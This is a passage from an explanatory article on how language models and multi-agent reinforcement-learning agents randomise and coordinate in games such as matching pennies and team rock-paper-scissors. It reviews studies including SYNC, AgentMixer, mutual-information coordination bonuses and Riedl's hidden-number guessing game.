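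Alternating produces the right frequencies, but the sequence is predictable. In ordinary matching pennies, an opponent who expected a switch in every round would win 80% to 99% of rounds after the first, for an average payoff of 0.6 to 0.98 per round. Strong coordination likewise requires more than matching frequencies.

Yang and Zhang found a similar pattern when they asked for several answers in one reply. With p just below one half, the first answer was nearly always "0", and the second was usually "1", which balanced the first. When they asked for ten answers with a 15% chance of "1", most models' replies clustered around one "1" each. Independent draws would give exactly one only about a third of the time.

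### Offering a random number generator

In another experiment, Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. The models could use or ignore it, and had to decide how to turn the number into an action. For example, if the instruction was to choose J with probability 1/4, a model could choose J whenever the number was below 0.25.

All six did this almost every time when Foster told them the probabilities. Their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce. So the models can carry out a mix if something else supplies the randomness.

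The models differed much more in the game, where they had to choose the mix themselves. Haiku used the generator in 99% of its decisions and came close to equilibrium in both roles, so its main difficulty had been carrying out the mix. Nemotron also used the generator most of the time and came close to 50% heads as Even. As Odd, however, it was randomising with the wrong probabilities: at x = 13 it played heads about 31% of the time, compared with 12.5% in equilibrium.

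Gemma 4 used the generator to randomise in 98% of decisions at x = 1, where nothing favoured either action, but in only 7% at the two larger prizes. Gemini's use fell from every decision at x = 1 to 38% at x = 13. Better randomness couldn't correct these two models' choice of policy, because they seldom used the generator when the prize was large.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, had separated deciding to randomise from producing randomness in a different way. Two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both pick an unused horse, and the faster one wins a point. If the opponent picks at random from the remaining horses, every order of racing does equally well on average, so both picking at random is an equilibrium. Before every round, the system suggested a randomly drawn horse to each model, and Yang measured how often the models accepted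 the suggestion.

The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, stuck to their own fixed plans whatever the prompt. The three stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted the random suggestions more often when the prompt included the fact that uniform randomising was the equilibrium. Because that hint gives away the answer, the result is better evidence of following advice than of recognising when to randomise. The stronger models also stopped randomising against weaker opponents, which was sensible because random play can't exploit a predictable opponent.

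Yang's study is small, with ten tournaments per pairing, and its models are now old. Still, its results, like Foster's, indicate that supplying random numbers solves a mechanical problem but leaves the model to decide whether to use them. Foster therefore suggests that anyone who already knows the right mix should give the model both that mix and a random number generator.

### How little an opponent needs to see

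To measure how much a model would lose through these habits, Foster split its replies to the same prompt in half. He used one half to pick the opponent's best fixed action, then calculated what that action would earn against the other half. The choice of action was therefore based on just 5 replies from a commercial model or 20 from an open-weight one.

| Model | Opponent's gain without a generator | Opponent's gain with a generator |
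|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

The gains are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all the prizes. An opponent who played Odd and won every round would gain 33%. An opponent who plays Even can gain more because the prize on heads is bigger, which is probably why Nemotron did so badly. As Odd, it nearly always chose the first action listed, so an opponent who knew the order could tell when to go for the prize.

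With the generator, the opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't prove that the two models are safe, because the opponent had only five replies to learn from. By Foster's estimates, an opponent who knew the models' exact probabilities for each prompt could gain up to 14% against Haiku and 18% against Luna.

His opponent has also already seen answers to exactly the same prompt, an advantage that a real opponent might lack. Foster leaves open whether the habits persist in other settings and whether opponents would learn to exploit them in practice. But an opponent could see such answers without having played the model before. At x = 13, an Odd player who has seen Gemma 4 play heads once, in a conversation with somebody else, can play tails and expect to win almost every time.

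## Training separate policies to act together

An opponent that learns would soon exploit a language model's fixed habits. But when both players of matching pennies learn, neither settles on one policy, because each keeps adapting to a policy that the other is about to change.

### Two learners chase each other

Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 be Even's and Odd's leans towards heads. A lean of −1 means always tails, 0 means a fair coin and 1 means always heads. Even's expected payoff is then xy, and Odd's is −xy. Suppose that each player repeatedly takes a small step, of relative size η, in the direction that raises its own payoff (gradient ascent). If both step at the same time,

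x → x + ηy and y → y − ηx

When Odd leans towards heads, Even moves towards heads. Once Even leans towards heads, Odd moves towards tails, and Even eventually follows. The pair (x, y) therefore travels around the equilibrium at (0, 0) instead of approaching it.

The path also drifts outwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η², because the cross terms cancel when the new leans are squared and added. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and the distance from equilibrium doubles every 139. If Even starts by playing heads 60% of the time and Odd starts at 50%, then after about 330 steps one of them plays the same side every time. Smaller steps slow the drift, and in the limit of infinitely small ones the path is a circle.

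If the players take turns, so that Odd responds to Even's new lean, the quantity x² + y² + ηxy stays constant. Their leans therefore follow a closed loop around the equilibrium, neither drifting away from it nor converging to it.

Replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe populations, have the same problem. An action becomes more common in proportion to how much better it does than the average:

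dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) and dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

Along any path, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so players who start elsewhere circle the equilibrium without ever reaching it.

### When the averages converge

The average policies can still converge. Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of Even's odds of playing heads, ln[p/(1 − p)], changes at the rate 2(2q − 1). It returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so 2q − 1 averages zero over the cycle and Odd plays heads half the time on average. Swapping the players gives the same result for Even. The argument requires both players to start with a positive probability on each action, since an action with probability zero stays at zero.

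A more general condition uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned per round with the best fixed action. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' regret tends to zero, their average policies become optimal, because their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium whose marginals are optimal. Gradient learners that stop at the edges of the policy space keep a small regret if their step size is fixed, roughly proportional to that size. The steps have to shrink over time for the regret to vanish.

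Over whole laps of the circle, the players' leans average to zero, and so does the product of the two leans. A table of frequencies would therefore look exactly like one for two fair coins, even though an opponent who knew either player's current policy could usually exploit it. Someone who trains a neural network this way and keeps only the final version has saved the policy at one arbitrary point on the circle. To play the average, they would have to save many versions and draw one at random for each round, or train another network to imitate the mixture.

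A small change to the updates makes the policies themselves converge. Each player takes a trial step, finds the best direction from there, and then takes the real step in that direction from the original point. Each update now multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, the distance halves every 139 updates.

Averaging does not always work, however. Suppose two drivers both keep left for the first half of their training and both keep right for the second half. Each driver's average policy chooses left or right with equal probability. If they follow these policies independently, they crash half the time.

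### Rock-paper-scissors for a team

Agents that sample their actions separately cannot carry out some good joint policies, however well they train. *A Cordial Sync* (Jain, Weihs and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two teammates play rock-paper-scissors against an adversary. The two teammates lose if their moves differ from each other. If their moves match, the usual rules decide the result. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The adversary knows the teammates' joint policy but not the moves they will draw from it.

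The best joint policy is for both teammates to play the same move, which is rock, paper or scissors with probability 1/3 each. This earns zero on average whatever the adversary does. Separate policies can't produce it, because its table of joint probabilities has rank three and theirs always has rank one. If each teammate independently chooses a move uniformly at random, their moves differ two-thirds of the time and they earn −0.667 on average.

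In the best separate policies that Jain and colleagues found, both teammates never play paper. Each plays rock with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and scissors otherwise. With only two moves in use, they match more often, about 51% of the time, but they are easier to beat. An adversary who plays rock or paper holds them to an average score of 5 − 4√2, or about −0.657, which is hardly better than they would get by choosing uniformly.

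Even a limited shared signal helps a good deal. If both players use a secret signal with two values to play rock together two-thirds of the time and scissors together otherwise, they can guarantee an average payoff of −1/3. With three values, they can guarantee zero.

### Sharing a random draw

Jain and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, which they call SYNC. Each agent learns several policies instead of one. At every step, the agents then choose their actions as follows:

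1. They exchange short messages, and each feeds the messages into its own copy of the same function, which gives a probability for each numbered strategy.
2. Each draws a strategy number from those probabilities. They use the same stream of random numbers, so they all get the same result.
3. Each samples an action independently from its own policy for that strategy.

For two agents with 13 actions each, 13 strategies are enough to produce any joint distribution. The agents can start with a common random seed or create one by announcing a number each and adding them up. (Against an adversary they should avoid the second method, because anyone listening could add up the numbers too.)

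Jain and colleagues tested SYNC on two simulated agents that had to carry a television through a living room. Each agent saw only its own camera image. At any moment, only 16 of the 169 pairs of actions were compatible. For example, the agents couldn't carry the television in opposite directions.

| How the agents chose | Trips completed | Probability given to incompatible actions |
|---|---|---|
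| Separately, without messages | 16.4% | 0.82 |
| Separately, after exchanging messages | 32.8% | 0.65 |
| With messages and a shared draw | 48.8% | 0.47 |
| The same, trained with a coordination loss | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| One central controller, with the same loss | 64.8% | 0.08 |

Most of the benefit came from the first few strategies. Agents trained with the coordination loss completed 50.2% of trips with two strategies, 56.9% with four and 58.7% with all 13. In a simplified version with three agents, those with SYNC completed 57.8% of trips, while those that sampled separately never succeeded. SYNC did not significantly change the success rate in an older task where the agents had to coordinate only once, to pick up the television.

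The coordination loss rewards the agents for spreading their probability evenly over all compatible pairs of actions. When the agents sample separately, adding this loss lowers their success rate from 32.8% to 9.9%. Jain and colleagues explain that if two agents must choose the same one of four directions, the separate policies that minimise the loss are uniform, so the agents would match only a quarter of the time. Replacing a shared coin with two separate ones causes the same problem. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agents gave less probability to incompatible actions with the loss (0.49) than without it (0.65), and still did worse.

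The rock-paper-scissors example is also an imperfect guide to the television task, which has no adversary. The agents could in principle agree beforehand on the best outcome of the shared draw, and their separate policies could then do just as well without it. The draw therefore probably helped by making good policies easier to learn.

### Why a reward for dependence can be zero

Another approach is to pay agents for coordinating. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed adding a bonus to the agents' common reward at each step:

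r + α · I(A₁;A₂|S)

The bonus is the intrinsic coordination between the agents' actions, weighted by α. As they point out, two agents who sample their actions separately after seeing the state have zero intrinsic coordination, whatever their policies are. The bonus is therefore always zero and gives the learning algorithm no signal for improving either policy.

Their solution is to deliberately add a common cause, a random variable Z that both agents receive along with the state. If Z is a fair coin and both agents play what it shows, the bonus is α.

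The algorithm still needs to estimate the bonus, which depends on the unknown probability of one agent's action given the other's. Kim and colleagues train a network q to predict it and use the inequality

I(A₁;A₂|S) ≥ H(A₂|S) + E[log q(A₂|A₁,S)]

The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the network's predictions, and this divergence can't be negative. For example, if both agents copy a fair coin but q gives the correct action only 90% probability, the right-hand side is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or 0.85 bits instead of 1. Raising the right-hand side encourages each agent to vary its actions while staying predictable to its partner.

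In *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) tested the method on simulated tasks such as catching prey and carrying an object together, where it did better than the other methods they tested. Early in training, four predators tended to explore in pairs, which helped because catching prey took two of them.

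After training, the agents need Z without a central controller to supply it. They can generate it from a shared seed, or simply fix it at its average value, which makes their actions independent given the state. The two options earned nearly the same in the predator task:

| Number of predators | Return with a shared random Z | Return with Z fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
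| 4 | 1,123 | 1,147 |

So the shared randomness seems to have helped during training, not afterwards, and the same may be true for the agents carrying the television. If Z were fixed for the rock-paper-scissors team, though, the teammates would always play the same move and the adversary would beat it every time.

Part of the improvement did not come from mutual information. Agents trained without Z, whose actions couldn't share any information given the state, still did better than agents trained only to vary their actions, though not as well as agents with Z. The researchers attribute this gain to the prediction network.

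### AgentMixer

If dependence is mainly useful during training, one could train a correlated joint policy first and then have separate agents imitate it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentMixer* why this can fail. Suppose two agents must cross through either of two passages, each wide enough for two small agents or one big one. Their sizes change between episodes, and neither can see the other's size. A joint policy that sees both sizes sends two small agents through the shorter passage. Agents that imitate it can't tell when their partner is big, so they sometimes get stuck. They would do better to always take different passages, but the joint policy never demonstrates this when both are small.

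AgentMixer therefore trains the joint policy and the separate policies together. A network called the policy modifier uses the full state to combine the agents' separate policies into a joint policy, which the agents follow to gather training experience. The joint policy's most likely combination of actions must consist of the most likely action under each agent's separate policy. When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, each agent sets its average action from what it can see, and the modifier uses the full state to set how widely the action varies around that average. After training, the designers discard the modifier.

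The joint policy may correlate the agents' actions less than its name suggests. In the continuous version, if each agent's random variation is drawn separately, their actions are still independent given everything the agents and the modifier observe. Knowing the full state then affects how much the agents explore, but doesn't make one agent's variation depend on another's.

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting separate policies form an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by changing its actions alone. In a one-shot game, agents with separate policies act independently, so this is just an approximate Nash equilibrium, which can still be a poor outcome for a team, as it was in the three-player pennies game. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of ε, and any set of policies satisfies the condition if ε is large enough.

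The experimental results are more informative. In simulated robots whose limbs each observed only themselves, AgentMixer did much better than the other methods on the hardest tasks, where most of them learned nothing useful. Agents that only imitated a fully informed policy did well in training but badly afterwards, as the example with the passages suggests.

Li and colleagues also tested AgentMixer on six maps of SMACv2, a benchmark based on the video game StarCraft II. It won 66% to 71% of battles between teams of five, compared with 51% to 63% for the best alternative on each map. With teams of ten, it led on one map, tied on another and lost on the third, by 47% to 52%. Li and colleagues claim that it did better on five of the six maps, but their own figures support four. The methods that tied with it and beat it with teams of ten had access to more than local information during the tests.

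None of this would help the rock-paper-scissors team, because AgentMixer's final policies are separate and the best known result for separate policies is −0.657. To do better, the teammates would have to keep a shared secret while they play.

### Partners from another training run

Agents that train together can also become dependent in ways their designers don't want. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same pair of agents several times, then made each first agent play with the second agent from every other run. If D is the average reward with the original partner and O is the average with partners from other runs, the loss is

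(D − O)/D

Agents that learn together can do worse when paired with agents from other training runs, a problem called joint-policy correlation. In a game of laser tag on a small grid, switching to such partners cut the average reward from 30.4 to 20.0, a loss of 34%, although every agent had trained in the same way. The loss was 72% on a larger map and close to zero in two other games that needed little coordination. When the agents trained against mixtures of earlier policies instead of a single partner, the loss on the small map fell to about 6%.

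Later work on zero-shot coordination, including Treutlein and colleagues' lever games, showed that a better learning algorithm can't always remove this loss when a game has several equally good conventions.

A shared seed doesn't solve this problem either, because the agents must also translate the random numbers into moves in the same way. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors teams have each learned to respond to a signal with three values, but each training run has assigned the three moves to the values at random. If we pair one player from each team and give both the same signal, one such pair in six will always match, half will match for only one of the three values, and a third will never match. On average, they match a third of the time, no better than if each chose uniformly at random.

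### Copies of one language model

Copies of a language model have the opposite advantage of coming from the same training run. Sending the same prompt to two copies in separate conversations produces two independent samples, so the copies' actions share zero bits of information given the prompt. They may still make the same choice nearly every time because the model's policy is predictable.

Foster's matching pennies data give an idea of how strong this is, although he didn't pair copies of a model. Two copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 playing Even for the biggest prize would agree at least 90% of the time without a random number generator. With a generator, they would agree only about half the time, if Haiku's choices varied little between prompts.

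The wording of the prompt can act as a shared signal. Gemma 4 always chose the first action listed when it played Even for equal prizes, so two copies in that role would always match if their prompts listed the actions in the same order, and never match if one prompt reversed the order. The copies would coordinate without communicating or intending to, and whoever writes the prompts would determine whether they match.

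Copies in different roles can also make opposite choices. If two copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash played each other with a prize of 13 and no generator, Even would lose almost every round and average about −0.98, whereas it would average 0.75 at equilibrium.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Tasks that require copies to do different things are harder. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of language models play a guessing game in which each agent names a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of their group or one another's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

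If ten agents always name the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 243. Their total also changes by at least ten whenever they adjust, so they are likely to overshoot, correct and overshoot again. To reach the target, some agents have to respond differently from the rest.

In a first set of 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, each additional group member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%, perhaps because randomness helps identical agents drift apart. Riedl then ran 200 groups of ten agents in each of three conditions:

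- In the plain condition, agents received only the rules.
- In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, with a name, an occupation, personality traits and values.
- In the third condition, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The groups were about equally successful in all three conditions, with no significant differences. Riedl's main interest, however, was in how they coordinated, which he measured with several tests. One looks at pairs of agents and asks how much synergy their current guesses contain about the pair's next guesses. Another considers the group's error V, the total minus the target, and subtracts what the individual guesses X₁, X₂ and so on predict from what the error itself predicts:

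I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

A positive result means that the current error predicts the next error better than the summed contributions of the individual guesses. If many agents carry the same information, the sum counts it repeatedly, so the result can be negative even when there is synergy.

Riedl shuffled the data in two ways to see what chance alone would produce. One shuffle breaks the link between each agent and its guesses over time. The other shifts the agents' sequences relative to one another, which preserves each agent's habits but disrupts the alignment between agents.

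Both tests found significant synergy in all three conditions. For the group error, the evidence was strongest in the plain condition (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest with the instruction to think about others (p = 0.02), so what this test detects is not limited to the more coordinated groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance if the test is well calibrated. The combined result was still highly significant, which can happen when many groups have moderately low p-values, but a result that arises this way is sensitive to small flaws in the comparison with chance.

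The total can also influence the next round without any agent thinking about the others, because the experimenter adds up the guesses and announces the result to everyone. Riedl allowed for this with a baseline in which agents respond to the announced result but not to each other, and reports that the synergy remained.

The instruction made a clearer difference to two other measures. Agents with personas developed more stable differences, such as one agent regularly guessing higher than another, and this effect was stronger when they also had the instruction. The guesses of three agents together carried significant information about the next group error only with the instruction, and even then they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because pairs of agents were aligned, and describes their collective state as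 informationally redundant.

The link to performance is weaker. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl also tested whether the instruction improved results by increasing synergy, but the estimated effect was small and just short of significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, all now old. Three did about as well as GPT-4.1, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop overshooting. Qwen3, the only reasoning model, sometimes got stuck deliberating over how to reconcile its own search strategy with feedback that depended on the other agents.

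### Does synergy mean that agents are cooperating?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use these experiments to argue for a stricter definition of emergence. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This improves on calling any successful group more than the sum of its parts, because researchers can test claims of emergence against the definition and find them false.

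However, they go beyond the original results of the guessing game when they write that the instruction to think about others "shifts coordination toward synergy dominance". The 2025 paper found the weakest evidence of synergy in the group error under that instruction, and attributed the groups' stability to redundancy.

Riedl and Rosas also argue that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information. This is true if the copies always act alike, but copies that sample separately from a shared policy can also provide synergy. Suppose two copies of the same program play matching pennies, each tossing its own fair coin. One coin alone gives no information about who will win, but the two together determine it, so they carry 1 bit of synergy about the outcome. By this measure, two opponents in equilibrium have as much synergy about who wins as any pair of players can,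 even though they act independently and want opposite things.
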